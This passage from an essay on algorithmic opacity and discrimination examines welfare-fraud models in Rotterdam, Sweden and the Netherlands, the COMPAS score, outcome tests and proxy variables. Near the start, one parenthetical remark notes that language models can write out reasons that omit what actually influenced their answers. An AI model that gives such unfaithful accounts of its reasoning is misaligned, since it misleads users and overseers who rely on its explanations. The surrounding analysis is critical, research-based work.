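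Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was opaque in all these ways. The city refused to release the training data. A welfare recipient who obtained the model file would have needed a programmer to make sense of it. The programmer could read any one of its 500 decision trees, but couldn't work out from reading them how all 500 trees and 315 inputs combine. Disclosure removes only the secrecy, so the recipient would still need expert help, and the expert would need to experiment on the model, as the reporters did when they changed everyone's gender and compared the scores.

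Complexity can also be a choice. The lawyers Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that whoever builds a system decides how complex to make it, and that simpler models often perform nearly as well. Even a model that nobody can follow step by step has an objective, a list of inputs and a set of training data, all of which its owner could describe. An agency that refuses to release the list of inputs because "machine learning is a black box" is using complexity as an excuse for secrecy. (Language models can also mislead people by writing out reasons that omit what influenced the answer.)

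### Which part of the system someone understands

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel asks what skilled people with full access to a system may still fail to understand, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training. She separates three kinds of knowledge, none of which guarantees the others. *Functional transparency* means knowing the general rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out that rule. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular data and a particular machine.

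Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results, which exposed coding errors that their field had not noticed. Until then, the scientists knew which calculation they wanted, but not that the code was performing it incorrectly.

Neural networks often present the reverse difficulty. An expert can trace every number through a small network and still be unable to explain why it classifies an image correctly. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, the training procedure and the rule it produces. A developer may understand the training procedure thoroughly but barely understand the resulting rule.

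Bias that comes from the data may be invisible in the rule and the code. Creel's example is a score that predicts reoffending from a defendant's earlier arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. A program that adds a point for each arrest will overestimate the risk of reoffending for defendants from the group that the police arrest more readily. The rule is simple and the code contains no mistakes, so an auditor who reads only these will find nothing wrong. To find the bias, the auditor has to know how the police came to make the arrests.

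### Opaque to whom, and when?

Another philosopher, Paul Humphreys, defined opacity relative to an observer. In a 2009 formulation that Creel quotes, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. On this definition, anyone who calls a system "opaque" needs to specify to whom.

The relevant information depends on what the person has to do. An applicant who has lost a benefit needs to know which facts counted against her so she can correct a mistake. An official who reviews flagged cases needs the reason for the flag. A regulator looking for discrimination needs error rates for each group, and a court needs to know enough about the rule to decide whether it is lawful. The source code alone would rarely provide all this information, and the law does not give everyone the same right to an explanation.

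The time matters because models change. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so an auditor who had worked out how one version behaved could not assume the next would behave the same way.

An agency sometimes has a good reason to keep information from its own staff. DWP, for instance, hides its model's flags from the officials who review requests, which makes it harder for them to defer to the score. Telling officials that a case is high-risk without saying why makes deferring easier, because they have no way to check the suspicion.

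### A readable program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a simple computer program in the 1980s to help select applicants. Its rules marked down women and people with non-European names. The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race discrimination law, investigated the school.

The program was opaque to applicants because they did not know its rules existed, not because it was complex. Anyone at the school who could read the program could see what it did with an applicant's sex and name. To a woman whom the school turned down, it was as opaque as a neural network with a million parameters. She knew her grades and the outcome, but could not have learned from them that she had lost marks for being a woman.

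Disclosing the rules would have exposed this bias immediately, because they penalized people directly for their sex and foreign-sounding names. Readable rules can also discriminate in less obvious ways. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hand-written rule that denies a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude women who have taken maternity leave. Someone who understands the rule could still miss this if they don't know how the agency records maternity leave and how long women typically take. The paper adds that thousands of simple rules can interact in more ways than anyone can keep in mind, so rules written by people aren't always easier to understand than rules learned from data.

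### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any overpayment. In 2013, the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a *risk classification model* to pick out applications that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

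The developers compared past applications that the authorities had classified as correct or incorrect. The resulting model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The authorities automatically approved low-risk applications and sent those with the highest scores to an official, while suspending the family's payments. One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and not being a citizen raised the score.

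People in different positions knew very different things about the model:

| Who | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| Reviewing official | That the application had a high score, but not why |
| Parent | Neither the score nor the fact that an algorithm had selected the application |
| Journalists and politicians | No meaningful information about how the model worked |
| Data Protection Authority, by July 2020 | That the model used citizenship |

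Amnesty International calls the model a "black box", meaning a system whose inputs and workings are hidden from its users and others. This definition covers secrecy as well as complexity, and here secrecy seems to have been the greater obstacle. An official can read a list of a few dozen factors with points attached. In an invented example, the screen might have shown that an application had scored 21 points, three of them because the parent was not a Dutch citizen. The model also had a self-learning component that could change how it worked without a programmer's intervention, so such a list might have needed frequent updating. But any lawyer who saw the line about citizenship would have recognized a problem. Amnesty International argues that greater openness could have exposed the discrimination earlier, which is convincing for a factor so easy to recognize.

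The Dutch government disputed part of this account, replying that checking for citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor and that the model processed no data on race or ethnicity. The first reply is weak, because two applicants who differed only in citizenship would get different scores. The second is compatible with Amnesty International's findings. Amnesty bases its charge of racial profiling on a further argument, that using nationality to look for suspected fraud treats people differently by ethnicity without an objective justification.

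### How much of the harm came from the model?

The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by the middle of that year 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

The model's share of the harm is much less certain, and Amnesty International does not attribute all of it to the model. Much of the damage came from what happened after an official opened a file. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature. If they labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they automatically added a finding of intent or gross negligence, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to reclaim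 money whether or not the accusation was right.

Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The Cabinet later admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality were more likely to face investigation, but it did not distinguish the model's selections from searches like this one.

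To isolate the effect of the citizenship factor, an investigator would have to rescore the old applications without it and see which ones no longer reached an official. If officials reviewed every application with at least 20 points, the invented parent with 21 points would not have been reviewed without the three points for citizenship, while a parent with 25 still would have been. The investigator would then have to use the files to trace how the review affected parents like the first. This would still miss any bias in the past decisions the developers used to build the model.

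### Gaming and trade secrets

Agencies and companies usually defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would give away trade secrets or allow *gaming*, in which people who know the criteria change their behaviour to get a result they don't deserve. New York City's school officials have used both arguments to justify not telling parents how an algorithm assigns children to schools. Swedish authorities have refused to disclose how they select people for welfare checks.

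Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions are met. The system must measure what the agency cares about loosely enough that people can improve their score without becoming more deserving. The disclosed details must concern something people can change. The change must be worth the effort and expense. And it must raise their score without a matching improvement in their real eligibility. A job applicant games the system if she lies about her experience, but not if she takes a course in the software the job requires or removes signs of her sex from her CV because the algorithm wrongly penalizes women.

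By these conditions, the risk of gaming could not justify hiding the Dutch citizenship factor, since a fraudster can't easily become a Dutch citizen to get a lower score. The same is true of age, the strongest input in Rotterdam's model.

Better measurement can also make gaming harder. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for ten hours of volunteering, anyone can qualify in a weekend. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, it can publish the rule without worrying, because hardly anyone would do that much just to get the job.

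The argument for trade secrecy is that companies will not invest in better systems if rivals can copy them. This has some force when a company sells a product to many customers, but little when an agency builds its own system with public money or orders a custom one under a contract that already covers development costs. Competitors can normally buy a product and take it apart, which limits how long a trade secret lasts. But a decision system makes separate decisions about thousands of people, and often only its operator can see them all together, so secrecy may last far longer than the company needs to recover its investment.

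### Secrecy that serves the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg treat the dispute as what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party acts for another but knows more and has different interests. The public is the principal, and the agency or company that runs the system is its agent. Private firms that make decisions about jobs, housing or credit also count as agents, because the law requires them to respect public interests such as equal treatment. The agent may use secrecy to hide careless work or mistakes that have no consequences for it.

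Amazon, for example, developed a program to screen CVs and found in testing that it disadvantaged women. A company with more qualified applicants than vacancies loses little if such a program rejects good female candidates, because it can fill the posts anyway, so the harm falls on the women it rejects. Similarly, a police force that buys crime-prediction software will complain if the software misses a crime, but has less reason to complain about false alarms. According to figures that Cofone and Strandburg cite for one such product, PredPol, between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were wrong, depending on the type of crime.

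They therefore propose that an operator first disclose its *error profile*, meaning how often the system makes each kind of mistake for each group. Suppose a benefits agency tests its system on two groups of 1,000 applicants (all numbers invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Eligible but refused | 30 | 70 |
| Ineligible but approved | 70 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

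The system is equally accurate for both groups, but its mistakes tend to favour group A and harm group B. It refuses 6% of eligible people in group A and 14% in group B. Since the groups contain equal numbers of eligible people, a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap.

Under the proposal, this pattern creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agency can rebut. It might show, for example, that group B's documents are harder to verify and that fixing the problem would cost more than it is worth. If the explanation fails, the agency has to reveal more, such as the make-up of its training data and its main design choices. It is harder for the agency to object that disclosure would help applicants game the system, because gaming produces undeserved approvals and this system already gives 70 of them to group A. If the agency has tolerated those, its concern about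 gaming looks like an excuse.

The table contains no inputs or weights, so publishing it would not help a fraudster or a competitor. NIST's face recognition tests support this part of the argument, since NIST publishes error rates by group for commercial algorithms without revealing how they work.

The test can raise false alarms because, when base rates differ between groups, even a conscientious designer has to let some measure of error differ too, as Chouldechova's equation shows. Unequal errors are therefore weaker evidence of self-interest than Cofone and Strandburg suggest when they call them "highly suggestive" of a principal-agent problem. Making the presumption rebuttable limits the harm from false alarms, but designers would probably still have to explain a large share of the systems in use.

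An error profile that shows few errors can also be misleading. Cofone and Strandburg would ideally compare each decision with the right one, for instance by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, but they would accept errors calculated from the training or test data as a minimum. Those calculations would not reveal label bias like that in the hospital software that predicted costs.

### The best case for keeping details secret

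Some accurate criteria stop working as soon as people learn about them. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a hideout that only members of a criminal gang use. Anyone who goes in is almost certainly a member, so the criterion is excellent. But the link between the building and gang membership is accidental, so if the gang learns that the police are watching, it can break the link by moving elsewhere or inviting outsiders to parties there.

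Some signs of welfare fraud may be similar. Suppose fraudulent claims often use bank accounts opened within the previous week. A fraudster who knew this would open the account earlier, while an honest claimant would gain little from knowing it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret criterion may be the best option when a replacement that people couldn't game would be too inaccurate or expensive. They also warn that disclosure can increase inequality if the advantaged group has more money and skill for gaming the system.

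This is a case for hiding particular details from particular people. The agency could keep the rule about new bank accounts from the public, show it to an independent regulator, and still publish the system's error rates and the inputs that nobody can manipulate. DWP did something similar when it used classified material to help persuade the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in its model. But claimants have to take the IMA's conclusion on trust, because they cannot see the evidence behind it.

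## Whether opacity hides bias: testing a system by its results

Claimants who cannot see the evidence about a system depend on someone else to find any bias in it. Critics of opaque systems fear that nobody will. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People find bias in a decision system by examining its workings or its results.
2. Opacity keeps them from examining its workings.
3. Often nobody examines its results either, because the people who want to lack the records, and the people who have the records don't look.
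4. A biased system can therefore stay in use without anyone noticing the bias.

The opening premise is close to true. A leak or a whistle-blower may lead people to suspect bias, but someone then has to confirm the suspicion in one of these two ways. But "workings" must include the history of the training data, because bias that comes from the data, as in Creel's arrest example, may not be visible in the rule or the code.

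Opacity does not necessarily hide bias. If a system is secret, the public can't inspect it, but its operator can, and so can a regulator with legal powers, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority did with the childcare benefits model. If a model is complex, it may be impossible for anyone to understand by reading it, but people with access can still run it and test its results for bias.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about results. An *outcome test* compares a system's decisions and errors across groups without looking inside it. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory test face recognition this way. If agencies tested all their systems this way and published the results, opacity would hide much less bias.

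Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined seven public agencies, including the police, the tax agency and the social insurance agency, in *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026). The agencies were well prepared to handle complaints of ethnic discrimination but seldom investigated the risk of it in their own decisions. Most of their preventive work consisted of general measures, such as training in public-service values. Some had begun to use statistics, surveys or observation, but many were unsure how to study the problem without breaking data protection rules.

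Complaints are a poor substitute for such studies because, as Riksrevisionen notes, people may find it hard to tell that an agency's decision about them was discriminatory. An applicant sees only one refusal and cannot compare the thousands of decisions in which discrimination would show up. Regeringen, the Swedish government, agreed that weak preventive work creates a significant risk of discrimination going undetected. However, the audit covered decisions by people as well as by software, so opaque algorithms are not the only reason agencies fail to test their results.

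The argument's conclusion is only that bias *can* persist unseen. Nobody knows how often it does, because the recorded cases are the ones someone found.

### Rerunning an algorithm and questioning a person

The main objection is that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, first explain why it is hard to prove that a person discriminated. A hiring manager may lie about why she rejected a candidate, or may not know. Even an honest manager can only guess whether she would have hired the same candidate had he been white. Statistics may not provide proof either. If a firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications plausibly matter for the job, an investigator will struggle to find two applicants who differ only in race.

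Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are opaque in one strict sense, since nobody can, in general, work out what a program will do just by reading its code. But an investigator who can run the program can instead change one fact in an application, rerun the program and see whether the decision changes, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model.

She can also ask where a disparity came from. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the developer has to choose which outcome the model predicts, which inputs it considers and which cases it learns from, and that each choice leaves a record. A court can read in that record which outcome was chosen and ask whether the choice was reasonable, whereas it has to infer what a human manager was looking for.

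These records can expose deliberate tampering. Suppose a developer hides a rule in the code that lowers every woman's score. An investigator who has the same data, inputs and outcome can train her own model and compare its predictions with those of the developer's model. If hers predicts much better, the developer's model departs from what the data supports.

The method doesn't work if the data is rigged. In an example from the same paper, an employer deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while, so that the records show minority workers performing badly. Retraining on those records reproduces the bias. An employer can also skew the records without meaning to. A manager who feels threatened by competent women may hire only those who interviewed poorly, and if nobody recorded the interviews, a model trained on the records will predict that women do worse than men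 with the same qualifications. To detect this, the investigator has to know how people got into the records, which she can't learn by retraining the model.

The objection also depends on someone having access to the system to test it. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require operators to store every component of a system, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Some systems retrain so often that their operators may not keep the old versions. Complexity alone therefore need not hide bias, but the objection does not apply to a system whose owner refuses to let anyone run it.

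An owner who does allow queries might falsify the answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, designed an audit in which an auditor sends chosen cases to a hidden model and estimates the largest gap between groups in its average output. They proved that a version of the method still works if the owner corrupts answers with a probability below one half, so the guarantee doesn't cover an owner who falsifies most of them. The method measures only differences in how the model treats groups, and it can't show which decisions were wrong because it doesn't use true outcomes.

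Experiments can reveal somewhat more about human discrimination than Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (one of Kleinberg's co-authors) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious CVs, giving some applicants typically white names and others typically Black ones. Applicants with white names received about 50% more calls. But each employer saw only a few of the CVs, so the experiment showed discrimination across a labour market and could not establish whether any particular manager had discriminated. An investigator can test an individual model more thoroughly, because they can repeat the same comparison on it a million times.

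### What an outcome test needs

An outcome test can work without the model, but it needs each person's group, the true outcome of each case, some cases chosen at random, and access to these records.

Agencies often lack data on the traits that a test needs to compare. Rotterdam's model had no direct measure of ethnicity, for example, so the reporters who tested it could not compare ethnic groups. Even when an agency records several traits, it may release them in separate tables, so no one can check how the system treats people with a combination of traits, such as women with a foreign background. A test also covers only the groups that the tester thought to compare.

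Officials must establish the true outcome independently of the system's own prediction, and equally carefully for every group. The American hospital software would have passed a test that used patients' costs as the true outcome.

An agency usually investigates only the people its system flags, so it learns how many flags were wrong. To calculate a false positive rate for each group, it also has to estimate how many people in the group are honest, which requires investigating random cases.

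The agency that runs the system usually holds all these records, and it has the most to lose from a bad result. In Britain, a test had found bias in police face recognition software, but the result was kept secret, and police chiefs knew of the bias for more than a year before the public did.

### Three years of refusals in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays a temporary allowance to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. It used a machine learning model to score applicants, and those with the highest scores automatically faced an investigation by staff who look for deliberate fraud. Although Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws, Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes the agency as by far the least transparent of those the newsroom approached in nine countries.

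The newsroom first asked for information about the model in October 2021, and the agency refused. Over the next three years, Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. The agency rejected nearly all the requests. It would not reveal how many people the model had flagged or whether the model was trained on random samples, arguing that fraudsters could use the information. As an experiment, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it replied that they were confidential.

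ISF, the independent public body that supervises the agency, had studied the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected that finding. The reporters asked ISF for the data behind its study, and ISF released the same dataset that the agency had refused to hand over.

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. For each person, the data records whether the investigation found a mistake in the application, though not whether the mistake was deliberate. It came in five versions, with breakdowns by sex, country of birth, foreign background, income and education. (Statistics Sweden counts people as having a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.)

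This was enough for an outcome test. Lighthouse Reports used the random cases to estimate how many of the 977,730 applicants were in each group and how many in each group had made mistakes. For example, men made up 43.94% of the random cases, which implies about 430,000 male applicants. With these estimates, the reporters could calculate a false positive rate for each group.

| Comparison | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Share of flags that were correct |
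|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign against Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree against degree | 3.31 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below against above the median | 2.97 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

The model selected only about one applicant in 190, so these ratios compare small risks. But an investigation could leave a parent without money for essentials while it lasted.

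### Evidence that women were over-selected

The case for bias is clearest for women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample of roughly 590 women and 460 men. If about a fifth of applicants make mistakes, as the agency found in a random sample of applications, the estimated difference between the sexes has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Women's true mistake rate could therefore be slightly higher than men's, perhaps 23% against 18%. But mistakes would then be only about 1.3 times as common among women, too small a difference to explain their higher selection rate.

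Flags on women were correct less often than flags on men, which suggests that the model overestimated the risk for women. Equal average risk does not quite prove this on its own, because the model flagged only people with very high scores, and women might have been over-represented among the riskiest applicants. If they had been, though, flags on women should have been correct at least about as often as flags on men.

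### The measure that favoured people of foreign background

The measures conflict for people with a foreign background. Among applicants who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. But the model's flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background, so by this measure people with a Swedish background were disadvantaged.

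An invented example shows how both results can hold. Two groups each contain 90,000 applicants. In the foreign-background group, 30,000 make mistakes, and in the other group 18,000 do.

| | Foreign background | Swedish background |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with mistakes | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| Applicants without mistakes | 60,000 | 72,000 |
| People flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 600 (60%) | 200 (50%) |
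| Wrong flags | 400 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 0.67% | 0.28% |

These figures reproduce all three ratios that Lighthouse Reports found. In the example, people with a foreign background make mistakes 1.67 times as often, but the model flags them 2.5 times as often, so the difference in mistakes does not fully explain the difference in flags. Other figures would also fit the ratios. But in the real data, the reporters found that the group's share of the flags exceeded its share of the mistakes in the random sample.

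An agency that wants to use its investigators' time well will care most about the share of flags that are correct, while an applicant who has done nothing wrong will care more about the false positive rate. Chouldechova's equation implies that the agency may be unable to equalize both measures across groups. An outcome test can measure this conflict but cannot show whose interest should prevail.

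### A fairness check that the model could pass

After ISF's criticism, the agency designed its own procedure for checking equal treatment. It refused to release any results, so Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the 2017 data.

The agency first compares each group's share of the random cases with its share of the people the model selected. The model fails this test for a group if the group's share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. For each group where the model fails, the agency compares the group's share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a second failure. The agency's lawyers then decide whether to use the model anyway.

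People with higher education were the only group to fail the first step, because their share had halved, but they passed the second, so the agency would have had no reason to adjust the model. The limits also allow much larger gaps. Women made up 56% of the random cases, and their share of those selected could have risen to 78% before the men's share halved. The model could have selected about 3.5 women for every man and still passed.

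Neither step compares false positive rates, so the procedure could not have found the gaps that affected people who had done nothing wrong. An agency can have all the records it needs for an outcome test, run one, and still miss the bias because it chose a weak test. Outsiders could criticize this test only because the reporters obtained a description of it through a freedom-of-information request.

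### What secrecy hid, and what it didn't

The agency did not dispute the reporters' results or the design of their analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. This argument is hard to accept because the agency can delay payments during an investigation. It also doesn't explain why the agency built a procedure for equal treatment in selection. When asked about that, the agency replied only that the procedure was "appropriate".

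ISF reported unequal treatment in 2018 despite the system's secrecy, but that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the finding for years and still prevents them from explaining it. Lighthouse Reports never obtained the model or a list of its inputs, so the reporters could not tell whether women scored higher because of an input for sex, a proxy such as part-time work, or skewed training data. They also could not examine combinations of traits. The agency refused to release data from after 2017, so nobody outside it knows whether the gaps grew or shrank.

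Secrecy also kept the people under investigation from knowing that an algorithm had picked them, so they had little reason to complain about it.

The agency's justification was the threat of fraud. It estimated that fraud accounted for 800 million of the 1.3 billion kronor it wrongly paid out each year under the scheme. But it counted an application as fraudulent if it contained two or more wrongly paid days, even without proof of intent. Raising the threshold to four days reduces the share of faulty applications that count as fraud from nearly a quarter to just over 6%. Even if fraud were as common as the agency believed, error rates by sex or background would not help anyone commit it, and the agency declined to explain how they could.

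The Lighthouse Reports article had consequences that ISF's report did not. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the article. The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025).

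The agency said it had withdrawn the model to check whether it complied with the EU's new AI rules. It told Computer Weekly, for *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it had no plans to bring the model back because it now receives data on absences directly from employers. By then the system had been in use for about 12 years. Because the case closed without a ruling, the public still does not know which inputs produced the gaps.

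### COMPAS, a secret formula in court

A similar dispute arose earlier in the United States over the COMPAS reoffending score. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge who had seen Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it.

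The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and reports that include one must carry a warning to the judge that the formula is secret and that researchers have questioned how it treats minorities.

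Under the ruling, Loomis could correct a wrong answer but could not find out how much it had affected his score. The two sides also disagreed about how the formula used his sex. Loomis said that being a man raised his score, while the state said that the company used sex only to compare him with other men. Anyone with access to the formula could have settled the dispute quickly.

By contrast, reporters found the evidence on race without access to the formula. Two months before the ruling, the newsroom ProPublica published an outcome test of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and checked who had faced new charges within two years. Among people with no new charges, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

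Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black people and 59% of white people later faced new charges, so the score meant about the same for both groups. Both sets of figures are correct. Overall, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants faced new charges, and when base rates differ that much, similar false discovery rates tend to come with unequal false positive rates. Publishing the formula would not have resolved this disagreement about what fairness requires, or shown how far the new charges reflected differences in policing.

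Investigators of these systems had different records and could answer different questions:

| | Rotterdam | Sweden | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could they run the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Did they know the outcomes? | No | Yes | Yes, as new charges |
| Could they compare error rates? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could they isolate the effect of one input? | Yes | No | No |

Investigators could use the results to measure who was affected by the errors, and the model to find out which traits raised a person's score. They would need both to establish that a group suffers more errors and why, and the owner did not provide them in any of these cases.

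### Are human decisions any more transparent?

If a judge had sentenced Loomis on a hunch, nobody could have inspected the hunch either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people don't meet. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A judge may choose an outcome and then search the precedents for a justification. Yet in 2018 a British House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to use an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions.

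Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think the explanation should resemble those people give each other. A loan officer might cite an applicant's debts and unstable income, and nobody asks what happened in the officer's brain. On this view, an algorithm that provides a few main reasons is transparent enough, and insisting on simpler models could lead to worse decisions.

Their evidence about people is convincing, but it undermines this standard as a safeguard against bias. If an official can give reasons for a decision without noticing the prejudice behind it, a machine that gives the same kind of reasons can also hide bias. Requiring the same transparency from machines as from people might be fair, but it might not be enough to protect the people being assessed.

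In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if opaque AI were as transparent as people are, that would not make it equally safe. Human minds evolved slowly and are opaque in much the same way as one another, so people know roughly which prejudices to expect. AI systems vary far more, change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill worries that they will develop new forms of racism and new ways to hide it.

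Hill offers no documented case of a prejudice that only a machine could have, and the biases in Rotterdam, Sweden and the American hospital affected groups that have long faced discrimination. But this may partly reflect which traits people tested. An outcome test by sex or nationality will not reveal a penalty on some unfamiliar combination of traits, and a model with 315 inputs could easily contain one.

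Other critics of the double-standard argument point out that when a machine fails because of a technical detail, only a technical explanation will locate the fault. For example, the hospital software's explanation for a low score might have been that the patient was unlikely to need much care. That sounds reasonable, but seeing the mistake required knowing that the developers had used cost as a stand-in for need.

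One flawed model can misjudge applicants across a whole country, far more people than a single prejudiced official deals with. But a model that applies one rule to everyone also leaves a clearer pattern in the records than hundreds of officials with different habits. In Sweden, a few thousand cases were enough to reveal such a pattern.

There is also a philosophical argument that opacity does harm even when error rates are public. On this view, a society decides whether a practice is discriminatory by debating how to weigh concerns such as equal opportunity, efficiency and past injustice. To take part, people need to know which traits a system uses, where its data came from and how these affected the outcome. Opacity hides these facts, so it can weaken a society's ability to agree on what counts as discrimination.

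Austria's public employment service, AMS, developed an algorithm meant to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. Published documentation showed that at least some versions of the model gave women and disabled people a negative weight. Critics called this discrimination, while the head of the service defended the algorithm as a way to improve its advisers' decisions. Publishing the documentation did not settle the dispute, but it let both sides see what they disagreed about.

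The argument also applies to people, since an official who hides her real grounds keeps them out of public debate. But it does identify a limit of outcome tests, which can show a disparity without revealing the grounds for the decisions. Swedes learned that applicants without a degree were over three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with one. They could not discuss whether the agency had a good reason for using the inputs that caused this, because it never disclosed them.

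## Whether reading a model reveals its bias

If Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had published its model's inputs, people could have argued about whether each one was justified. But someone can read a model's complete formula and still not learn that it treats one group worse than another. How closely a proxy such as a postcode tracks ethnicity depends on who lives where, and the formula doesn't contain that information. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model is a good test of this because the city designed it to be readable and excluded traits such as sex and nationality from its inputs.

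### How a postcode stands in for ethnicity

In a hypothetical city, 10,000 people have applied for welfare, and 2,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority. Most of the minority applicants live in the north.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 1,500 | 500 |
| Majority applicants | 500 | 7,500 |
| Applications that officials labelled suspicious | 500 (25%) | 900 (11.25%) |

In both districts, officials labelled 30% of minority applications and 10% of majority applications as suspicious. A model that receives ethnicity as an input learns to score minority applicants at 0.30 and majority applicants at 0.10. With a threshold of 0.20, it flags every minority applicant and no majority applicants.

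The city then deletes ethnicity and retrains the model on postcodes alone. The new model gives everyone in the north a score of 0.25 and everyone in the south about 0.11, so it flags the whole of the north. That is 75% of minority applicants and 6.25% of majority applicants, so it is still 12 times as likely to flag someone from the minority. It now also flags the 500 majority applicants in the north because of how officials judged their neighbours.

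If the city deletes ethnicity from its files as well as from the model, the disparity also becomes harder to measure, because nobody can calculate the 75% and the 6.25% from those files. An auditor could estimate them from census figures for each district. But a real model has more inputs, so the people it flags in a district may differ in ethnic makeup from the other residents, and the estimate could be badly wrong.

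Removing the postcode as well may not help, because several weak clues can together indicate who belongs to the minority. Suppose five facts about an applicant are each true of 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority, and are otherwise unrelated. Each fact that is true of an applicant multiplies the odds that they belong to the minority by 1.5. If all five are true, the probability rises from 20% to about 65%. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) gives spending patterns, living arrangements and missed medical appointments as examples of inputs that can carry such information.

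Removing a model's direct dependence on sex can change its predictions very little. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) used American census records to compare two versions of a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The first used sex as an input, while the second's output did not depend on it. The two versions made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The second version relied more heavily on marital status and family relationship, which reveal much of the same information.

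### Models that infer race from medical data

Even measurements of the body can act as proxies. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the recorded race or ethnicity of American intensive care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by diagnosis, sex, approximate age and severity of illness. Their tuned model reached an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

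A doctor looking at the numbers would hardly have noticed a difference. A typical heart rate was 87 for Black patients and 84 for White patients. A formula that adds one weighted term per input reached an AUC of only 0.61, so much of the information lay in patterns that such a sum misses.

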